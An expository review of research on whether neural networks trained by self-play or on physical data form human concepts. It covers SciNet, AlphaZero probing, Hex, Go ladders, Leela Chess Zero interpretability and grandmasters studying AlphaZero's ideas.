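Huh and colleagues say their argument covers only systems trained to do well at many tasks. A special-purpose system may find shortcuts, or useful representations "detached from reality". AlphaZero is special-purpose, so the hypothesis makes no firm prediction about it.

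### Networks that rediscover physics

Physical measurements contain less human influence than photographs, and physicists already know which concepts explain them. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built a network called SciNet to test whether a machine would arrive at the same concepts. One part of SciNet compresses observations into a few numbers, and another part answers questions using only those numbers. After training, the researchers compared the numbers with the quantities in physics textbooks.

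In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars when seen from Earth, but as seen from the Sun, Earth and Mars always move forwards, by about 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week. SciNet stored the Sun-centred angles, although its data contained only the view from Earth. Copernicus made the same change in the sixteenth century.

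The result depends heavily on the designers' choice to let SciNet update its two stored numbers in only one way, by adding the same amount every week. In the simulation, where the orbits are perfect circles, the Sun-centred angles change at a steady rate and the Earth-centred angles don't. Without this constraint, there would have been no particular reason for the network to store Sun-centred angles. Physicists often prefer variables that change in a simple way, so the choice was reasonable, but it gave SciNet a human standard for a good concept.

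SciNet also stored two weighted sums of the angles rather than each angle separately. If both angles grow by a fixed amount per week, so does any weighted sum of them. Iten and colleagues could interpret the sums because they knew which angles to look for. They acknowledge that extracting insight from entirely new representations "remains challenging".

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes an extension of SciNet that looks for equations as well as variables. It recovered essentially the same theory of quantum spin that physicists have. Physicists had a visible sign of spin in the Stern–Gerlach experiment, in which an uneven magnetic field splits a beam of atoms in two. The system instead used data for a uniform field, where the beam leaves only one stripe. This is better evidence that the world leads different learners to the theory, because the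 system found it without the split beam.

### The right number of variables

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gave its system much less guidance. The system learned to predict the next frames in videos of nine moving things, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame consisted of 49,152 numbers, but a swinging pendulum can be described with two, such as its angle and how fast the angle is changing.

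Chen and colleagues estimated how many variables a system needs from how the network's internal states were spread out. If the states lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in about twice as many others. If they lie on a surface, it takes in about four times as many, and if they vary in four independent ways, about sixteen times as many. The estimates were close to the correct number for every system where physicists know it, including the double pendulum (one arm hanging from another), which needs four. A second network then compressed each state into that many variables.

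The variables were often unfamiliar. According to Columbia University's announcement of the work, two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of its arms, but the researchers couldn't identify the other two. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

Physics gives a reason to expect this. Chen and colleagues point out that a pendulum can be described by its kinetic and potential energy instead of the textbook angle and speed. The physical system determines how many variables a complete description needs, but those variables can be chosen in many ways. The unfamiliar variables may be complicated mixtures of the familiar ones. If so, people could learn them in principle, but few would find them useful.

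Researchers can also influence which variables a system finds. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a system required to find variables that change smoothly over time, which makes them easier to analyse. People still have to work out what the variables mean and check them.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

A network can also predict well without using anything like the textbook theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had been using Newton's law of gravity, but its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law. The formula also changed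 when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular cases. Kepler did something similar when he described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force. The network's failure to find Newton's law therefore doesn't make its concepts alien, but it shows that accurate prediction on one task isn't enough to produce the concept physicists consider fundamental, even in a world that follows that law exactly.

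Training on more varied tasks may narrow the range of theories that networks learn. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), by Fu, Liu and Tegmark, describes many networks that learned mechanics from different random starting points. When trained only on simple systems, such as a spring, the networks learned various theories that all fitted the data. As the researchers added more systems, the theories became more alike, although the networks sometimes split into groups.

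Most networks also switched from one human formulation of mechanics to another. The Hamiltonian formulation describes a system by its positions, momenta and total energy, and the Lagrangian one by its positions, velocities and the difference between kinetic and potential energy. Both make the same predictions, and both calculate motion from how a single quantity changes. Fu and colleagues had designed each network to learn such a quantity and calculate motion the same way. The experiment supports Huh and colleagues' claim that fewer solutions work when a network must perform more tasks, but human physicists had already supplied the general form of the solutions.

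### Grid cells in trained agents

Networks and brains seemed to converge in how they handle navigation. As a rat moves, some cells in its brain fire at places that form a regular triangular grid across the floor. In 2018, Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track its position in a simulated room from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity. The team had not specified a grid, so the pattern looked like a natural solution for tracking position.

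Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks on similar tasks, and most learned to keep track of their position without developing grids. Grids appeared only with particular settings, especially for how researchers encoded the position the network had to report. Banino's network, for instance, had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which in animals respond to particular locations, so its training target already contained knowledge of the brain.

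Sorscher and colleagues, who had also trained networks that developed grids, replied that theory explains which settings produce grids. Both sides can be right. If grids are the best solution under certain conditions, they may be natural for animals that meet those conditions. But the task alone doesn't require a grid, since a network can track its position equally well without one.

### Learning from programs instead of the world

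All these networks learned about a world that researchers had chosen, whether a solar system or a room. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no such world in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two transformers, a generator and a learner, from random starting points. The generator writes short computer programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The learner practises predicting each next byte of the programs' output. Neither sees any text, images or other natural data in training.

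To reward the generator for writing useful programs, the researchers look at how the learner's settings have changed over the second half of its training so far. A program earns a high reward if learning from its output would change the settings a lot along the same line. Output that the learner has already mastered would hardly change them, and noise would change them in unrelated directions. The researchers decided against rewarding programs for being hard to predict, because random bytes are always hard to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them.

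Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code. Its prediction error L fell predictably with the amount of computing C spent on self-play, following the formula

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the error that remains no matter how much computing is used, and α is the rate at which the error above E falls as computing increases. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error above E. Published rates for networks that train directly on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. Although the learner's rate was higher, it wasn't better at text than those networks, because a network that has never seen English has a much larger E.

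The choice of programs mattered. A learner that trained on random programs in the same language improved much more slowly. Another learner trained on artificial grammars that researchers had designed to resemble the nested structure of language. It did better on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

The researchers explain the results by dividing the information in natural data into two kinds. One kind is contingent, such as the spelling of English words or the colour of grass, and a learner can get it only from the world. The other consists of patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, which a learner can pick up from programs. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect because it comes from how fast the error fell.

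The generator also found sequences that mathematicians know well. The table compares when each kind first appeared with when random programs would be expected to produce it. All the numbers wrap around to 0 after 255.

| Sequence | Example | First seen in round | Expected with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | About round 105 |
| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 256 | After round 53,000 |
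| Fibonacci | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | 512 | After round 53,000 |

Among 164 million random programs, some produced arithmetic sequences, which go up in equal steps, but none produced any of the other four kinds. This agrees with Minsky's much smaller search through small machines, in which the few interesting ones were all counting machines. Arithmetic sequences are easy to find by chance, but the other kinds appeared only because the generator was searching for material that would help the learner.

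The learner also learned to reverse a string, pick the larger of two numbers and add from examples alone, without further training. In the addition task, it first predicted common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and then its predictions became very uncertain. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and after about eight the upper half too. It seems to have acquired a usable form of addition, a human concept, without any human examples.

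People still had some influence. Cowsik and colleagues chose the settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the lowest error on web text and DNA. They tried several rewards before choosing this one, and added ten shortcut instructions to the programming language. Their networks were also small, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, so larger ones might behave differently.

The study is strong evidence that data from very different sources share some structure, and that a learner can find part of that structure without human data. It provides little evidence about which concepts the learner formed, because the researchers didn't examine its internal workings. For example, its lower error on photographs could come merely from expecting recent bytes to recur. No amount of training on programs could give the learner a concept of an eagle, since nothing in that training depended on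 eagles.

The list of sequences is also incomplete, because the researchers searched the generator's programs only for five families that mathematicians had already named. Other programs may have earned high rewards for patterns that nobody has described, and those patterns would be candidates for alien concepts. Each would come with a short program that produces it, so anyone trying to learn it would have a precise definition and as many examples as they wanted.

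## Do game networks trained by self-play contain human concepts?

Researchers who looked closely inside networks that learned chess, Hex and Go through self-play found many human concepts, along with a good deal of activity that no human concept explains. Cowsik and colleagues didn't look inside the network that learned from computer programs.

### 209 chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for the concepts that chess players use. Researchers had already found readable concepts in other networks, such as single units in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow. But those networks had learned from data that people made, and people had chosen the classifiers' categories. None of the networks was better than people at its task, so they may have been readable because they were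 relatively simple. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and it plays better than people do.

Chess concepts also have precise definitions, because programmers had to write them to build earlier engines. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a leading engine that scores positions for features such as material, mobility and king safety. Many are variants of one another, such as king safety for White, king safety for Black, and the difference between the two. The researchers wrote 116 more for specific patterns, such as a knight that attacks two valuable pieces at once or a pawn with no opposing pawns in its way.

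They then drew positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's activity on each. The network has 20 layers, and each layer represents a position as 16,384 numbers. For every concept, layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a separate probe by making this quantity small:

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ |w|

Here z is the layer's activity on a position, c is the concept's true value there, and the first sum runs over all N positions (up to 100,000). For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers also squeezed w·z + b into the range from 0 to 1. The second sum adds up the sizes of the weights, and penalising it drives most of them to zero. This limits the probe to a small part of the layer, which makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself.

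The researchers scored the probes on 30,000 positions they hadn't used for fitting. A probe for a numerical concept scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions were examples of the concept, so a probe that is right half the time scores 0 and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to the network before training, and fitted others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere.

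Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other concepts, was surprisingly easy to decode from the network. Beyond the tenth layer, the probe scored above 0.75 after the first 64,000 of a million training steps, meaning its squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. Probes also did well on whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. To represent a threat of mate, the network has to compute something about the opponent's next move without help from the search.

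Probes could read the number of a player's pieces from the raw board, but they could decode the difference in material between the two players only after the network had some training. Probes did badly on several pawn concepts, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their own bishop, but this may not mean the network lacks those concepts. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probes' weights is part of the reason, since there are many pawns and a probe would need many weights to track them all.

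The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), adds that scores for many concepts stop improving at about the tenth layer. The later layers must be choosing moves or "computing features outside our concept set". So up to half of the network may be computing things that these 209 concepts don't describe. The researchers also split each layer's activity into 36 factors without specifying concepts in advance. Some factors were easy to interpret, such as one that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Most of those in later layers remain unexplained. They could be alien concepts or the result of choosing the wrong number of factors.

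### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues also asked how AlphaZero's judgement of who is winning relates to human concepts. They predicted the network's value v from a few concept scores c, using

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A large weight means that AlphaZero's values rise and fall with that concept. By repeating this at many stages of training, they could see when each concept began to count.

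| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | AlphaZero learned most of what it would know about material |
| From about 32,000 | Its values began to depend on king safety, threats and mobility, and many concepts became easier to decode |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | It adopted standard openings |
| 128,000 | Its relative values for the pieces were close to those that beginners learn |

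The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, described much the same order before seeing the other results. He looked at 100 games from each of three matches between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. The version from 16,000 training steps lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its king when it played the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work. Kramnik's chess terms were enough to explain why one version beat another, although a grandmaster would be expected to describe games in those terms.

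When the researchers retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, the same concepts developed in much the same way. This supports the idea that the game determines which concepts a network forms, but it is only a partial test because both networks had the same design and training procedure.

Separate runs chose different openings. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of their probability to the Berlin defence, and the other two gave more than 85% to the traditional pawn move. Chess theory regards the two replies as about equally good, so runs may agree where one move is clearly better and differ where none is.

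AlphaZero's openings also developed in a different order from those in human chess. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves caught on over the following centuries. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 possible first moves the same probability and then ruled most of them out. The variety of human first moves rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 to about 3 (0 bits would mean that every game starts with the same move). The 0.33 figure is rough because only 135 games survive from before 1800, and AlphaZero's figure stays high partly because its training added random moves. In the training runs that came to prefer the Berlin defence, AlphaZero adopted it quickly, whereas people thought it slightly worse for Black until Kramnik championed it.

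The historical comparison covers only openings. Beginners, like AlphaZero, learn about material early, but McGrath and colleagues didn't try to determine when human players came to understand king safety or mobility.

### A close match with a different boundary

The probes covered only the 209 labelled concepts and used only positions from human games. They would have missed any concepts for situations that arise only in AlphaZero's own games. Some concepts may also be easier to decode in human games because certain pieces and pawns tend to appear together there.

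A probe can also score well when the network has a concept that usually goes with the labelled one but isn't the same. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. Both evaluate who is ahead, but AlphaZero's evaluation seems to include some of what is about to happen.

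Researchers could test whether a network uses a concept by changing that concept in a position and seeing whether the network's output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Suppose White can take a Black queen that is shielding the Black king from check. Moving the queen out of reach removes the threat to it but also puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's internal activity instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

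### Testing use in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether concepts are present in a program that plays a simpler game, Hex, and whether the program uses them. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to build an unbroken chain between their own two sides of the board wins. The program had learned on a 9 by 9 board by AlphaZero's method.

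Hex players learn patterns that help them connect pieces. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces don't touch but have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. The researchers chose seven such patterns and two kinds of cell that a player shouldn't bother to fill, including "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

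For each concept, researchers studying a Hex network generated 2,500 boards, some with the concept's pattern and some with its pieces scattered. They fitted probes to the network's activity on these boards, then fitted new probes after rearranging the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but made the boards meaningless as Hex. They counted only the difference between the two scores as evidence of a concept. Because a program generated the boards, the result doesn't depend on human games.

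To test whether the program could use a pattern, the researchers built boards on which it would lose unless it gave the right reply. In a bridge test, for example, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells and the program has to fill the other. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win.

The agent did worse with cells it should have left alone. At the end of training, it still made pointless moves in 25% of those tests, and the probe scores for these concepts were lower too. Its training gives the same reward for a win however long it takes, so a wasted move doesn't reduce the reward once a win is secure. These moves may just show that a concept people find useful is of little use under this reward, though a human player would probably see them as a lack of understanding.

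The program started to pass the tests before the probes could find the concepts in its network. The search found the right replies first, and the network seems to have absorbed the concepts as it learned to imitate the search. Someone who looked only at the network at that stage would have concluded that the program lacked concepts it already used in play. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's network without its search, so they could have missed concepts in the same way.

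AlphaZero's network had the board's grid built into it, but the Hex network received the cells as a plain list and had to learn which were neighbours. About three-quarters of the way through training, the cells it represented most similarly were nearly always neighbours. A network can therefore learn at least one basic spatial concept from the game without help from its design.

The network could pass every test of helpful patterns by stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so a single general concept might explain much of its success. Lovering and colleagues point out that performance differed between patterns, which suggests the specific pattern still matters, though the differences were small. They didn't disrupt the network's representation of a bridge to see whether its play got worse.

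### Ladders in Go

Ladders are one of the first things people learn in Go. One player tries to capture a group of stones, the other extends the group to escape, and the attacker blocks it again. The moves repeat in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. Whether the group escapes often depends on whether a stone of its own color, called a ladder breaker, is already in its path.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero learned much of what Go players know. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. The researchers were surprised that it learned ladders only much later in training.

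The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains that people see the repeating pattern in a ladder and quickly extend it in their heads, while AlphaGo Zero had to find out by trying moves. In *About the fact that ladders appeared so late* (2017), a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, Brian Sheppard wondered whether the network learned ladders late because of its design. Its layers combine information from neighbouring points, which suits most of Go but makes it hard to connect a group in one corner with a stone in the opposite one. Another contributor thought ladders were hard to learn gradually because there are few simple cases to start from. Nobody in the discussion tested these ideas.

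Any of the three explanations could be right, and all of them attribute the difference to how the learner works. Like counting, ladders may be easy to describe but hard for some learners to discover.

Later Go programs did learn about ladders, to varying degrees. Lovering and colleagues cite evidence that ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero, only partly mastered them. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces the detection of ladder breakers in Leela Zero, an open-source program, to a small part of the network and reports that this part has a causal role. So a self-taught network can learn and use the concept that human beginners learn first, even if it learns it late.

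### Taking Leela Chess Zero apart

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, learned chess by self-play, as AlphaZero did. Its recent networks are transformers that represent each of the 64 squares separately and pass information between them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the computation of one of these networks into features without specifying in advance what to look for. Its tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce each part's output from its input, using only a few features at a time.

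Three chess players, two rated above 2,000 and one above 1,000, looked at where features were active and scored the consistency of each pattern from 1 to 5. Features from one part of the network averaged 4.15, those from the part that passes information between squares averaged 3.73, and the network's raw neurons averaged 2.05. The players also judged the features somewhat more complex than the neurons, so the features didn't score higher just because they were trivial.

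Lin and colleagues then wrote a rule for each selected feature and checked it against the boards. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

| What the feature seems to track | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
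| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of mate by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

The simplest features match human concepts exactly. The more tactical ones usually have high precision but low recall, which Lin and colleagues attribute to several features each covering part of one human concept. If they are right, each feature is more specific than its name suggests. For example, the feature for mate threats by the queen is active in only a tenth of such cases, and we can't tell from the name what distinguishes that tenth from the rest. A feature like this could represent a concept that players don't have, despite its familiar name.

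The study lists only features that the researchers could interpret, so it can't show what share of the network is readable. They also fitted the features to positions from human games on the website Lichess, which makes concepts that matter only in other positions harder to find. Still, they found familiar concepts in a transformer without specifying them in advance. Probes had found similar concepts in AlphaZero's very different network, so it is less likely that AlphaZero's design alone produced them.

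Lin and colleagues also changed features to test how they affected the network's moves. In one position, White can give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. By removing features one at a time, the researchers traced how the network used the support of White's bishop and the defence offered by a Black rook when it assessed the mate. They attributed the mate's low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence around one of White's own pawns. The concepts plainly affected the move in this position, but a study of one position can't show how often this happens.

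### When caution overrides the right answer

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues reported that one of Leela's networks looks ahead without using its search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the evidence. Jenner's team took puzzles with a single best line of play and ran the network on both the original position and a slightly altered one. They copied the network's activity for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. Copying the activity for the square where a later move in the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right first move. Cutting a particular connection between the squares of the first and third moves also had a large effect, and a probe could predict the third move from the network's activity.

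Thinking a move or two ahead is a human way of working as well as a human concept. But Sandmann and colleagues found that it doesn't always decide the network's move. They checked which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the right move at an intermediate layer but chose a wrong one at the final layer. They call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 that met their strict criteria. Nearly half ended in checkmate.

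Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. All three kinds of evidence from the earlier study appeared again, though the effects of interfering with the network were somewhat smaller. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose.

In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involved giving up material, compared with 26% of the solutions the network found. When the network rejected a solution, it usually chose a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favoured safety concepts over more aggressive ones. When the researchers pushed its activity in the opposite direction, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

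The network presumably learned this caution from its own games, where safe moves are usually better than spectacular ones. Sandmann and colleagues can describe both the solution and the habit that overrides it in human terms, so the mistake isn't evidence of concepts humans can't read. It does show that finding a concept, and even showing that it has a causal effect, isn't enough to predict what a network will do. In normal play Leela also searches ahead, which would put nearly all the weight on the right move in these positions.

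### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make the most direct claim that strong chess networks come to represent the game in alien ways. They probed an 18-layer transformer for six concepts, such as control of the centre and a well-placed knight that pawns can't easily chase away. In the early layers, their best method identified concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By the fifteenth layer, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. They conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and the deeper ones drift towards "alien representations".

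Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained this network in 2024 on positions from about 10 million human games on Lichess, with Stockfish assessing the moves, so it did not learn by self-play. It didn't have to copy human moves, but people's games determined which positions it saw, and it learned to judge them from an engine that people had designed, so it doesn't count as free of human data. The argument that a self-taught network would drift even further depends on how good the evidence for drift is.

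The study has several weaknesses. Its most flexible probe, which reads the activity for the whole position, scored between 57% and 67% on ordinary chess, worse than both simpler methods. It should be able to learn whatever they can, so its low scores suggest it was trained on too few labelled positions. The two simpler methods read only part of each layer's activity, so they could miss a concept that had moved elsewhere in the layer.

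Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in random places. They report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20%, and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. But their own results for each concept show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. Some decline is unsurprising, because the network and the probes had both learned from ordinary chess.

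A concept can also become harder to decode in later layers without the network becoming less human-like. The last layers have to produce a move, and they may discard information once they have used it. McGrath and colleagues offer this explanation for some concepts in AlphaZero, such as threats and imbalances in material, that are easiest to decode in early layers and harder to decode later. But the threat of checkmate in one move becomes easier to decode all the way through the network, and many other concepts level off.

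Deeper processing in a network isn't a reliable sign of non-human thinking. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of any chosen strength. Raising the strength from 700 to 2,500 moved the processing that finds certain tactics deeper by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer, out of eight layers, even though the network was imitating people at every strength.

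It is more relevant to compare weaker and stronger versions of the same self-taught network, as Olah's curve does. AlphaZero shows a hint of the fall he predicted. McGrath and colleagues report that as it improved, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's at first and then less like it. Stockfish's measure of material also became harder to decode from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have replaced these concepts with better ones that people don't have. But Stockfish 8's formulas are one group of programmers' attempt to put human judgement into numbers, and a strong human player might disagree with them too.

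## Can people learn what these networks know and people did not?

McGrath and colleagues looked mainly for chess concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts without labels and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn a concept from self-play that is new to them. Strong Go programs have been freely available since 2017, so researchers can also look for signs of learning in professional Go games.

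### Comparing a chosen line with a rejected one

Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rated clearly worse. If the chosen line follows a plan, some pattern in the network's activity should be stronger at every step of it than at the same step of a rejected line. They looked for a direction v, a list with one weight for each number in a layer, that solves this problem:

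minimise Σ|v| such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the layer's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in the rejected line. The left side must also exceed the right side by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would solve the problem.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the required margin was 1.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
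|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 2, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 3 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 3 | 7, 2, 4 | 5, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 1 |

The first number is always higher in the chosen line, while the other two are sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The smallest solution is therefore (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number.

Because the layers that mattered most in AlphaZero have 16,384 numbers, many directions would separate one chosen line from one rejected line by accident. To reduce this risk, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen one. They also started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice probably developed late in training.

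### A bishop that takes a detour

The grandmaster who tried one of the positions moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

Four moves after the detour begins, White lets Black take the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, in return for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White then simply continues developing its pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost without that pawn.

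Chess players already know about provoking weak pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In another position with the same concept, AlphaZero plans to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to reach long-term and defensive goals, but they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common.

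### Two filters

To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers collected other positions where the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. Their student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

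Students taught this way improved more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they did as well on the concept as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also did better on random positions, so the examples may have taught them chess in general. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

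The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers first compared the network's activity on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's games by measuring its rank, the number of independent directions needed to describe it. In the nineteenth layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of about 5%. The rank of the raw boards was slightly lower for AlphaZero (728 against 730), so more varied positions don't seem to explain the difference. But rank counts a direction even if the activity barely varies along it, so this is weak evidence of new concepts.

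The researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining candidate from directions found in human games, and again from the same number of directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. Passing this test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but a human player could still know the idea and seldom get a chance to use it.

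### What the first filter threw out

The rejected candidates matter because any concepts that nobody could learn would probably be among them. Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be familiar concepts or quirks of a single position. They attribute the loss of 97.6% of candidates to the rule for choosing a student, which suggests that weaker versions of AlphaZero often agreed with the final version too closely to serve as students. Candidates rejected for that reason would be easy concepts rather than alien ones.

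But a useful concept that was too hard for the student would also have failed, and the published figures don't separate such concepts from the others that failed. So we can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The student also has AlphaZero's design, so it might easily learn something that people can't, or fail to learn something that a grandmaster would understand after three examples.

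The search was also limited to concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and it assumed that one concept explains each plan.

### Four grandmasters

The four players were in the top 0.004% of ranked players worldwide, and all held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. Then they studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, but without a name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random.

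| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop's detour, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

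The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One found the positions "very complicated" and not easy to understand. In another comment, a player explained that a quiet queen move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and puts the queen on a better square for a later pawn sacrifice. The player couldn't have given those reasons from memorising the move alone, but did have AlphaZero's continuation to work from.

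### Did they learn the concepts?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, and with eight rises and two falls, each a whole number of puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would still be hard to attribute to luck, but the evidence would be much weaker.

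A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The researchers could compare a student network with one taught on random positions, but they had no grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions and then took the same test. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but note that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas.

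A player can also find the right move without knowing why it is right. Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution. They also asked the players to summarise their thinking, but a player could have a good reason for each move and still not see what the puzzles had in common. No one told the players which puzzles belonged together, and the researchers struggled to say what linked them.

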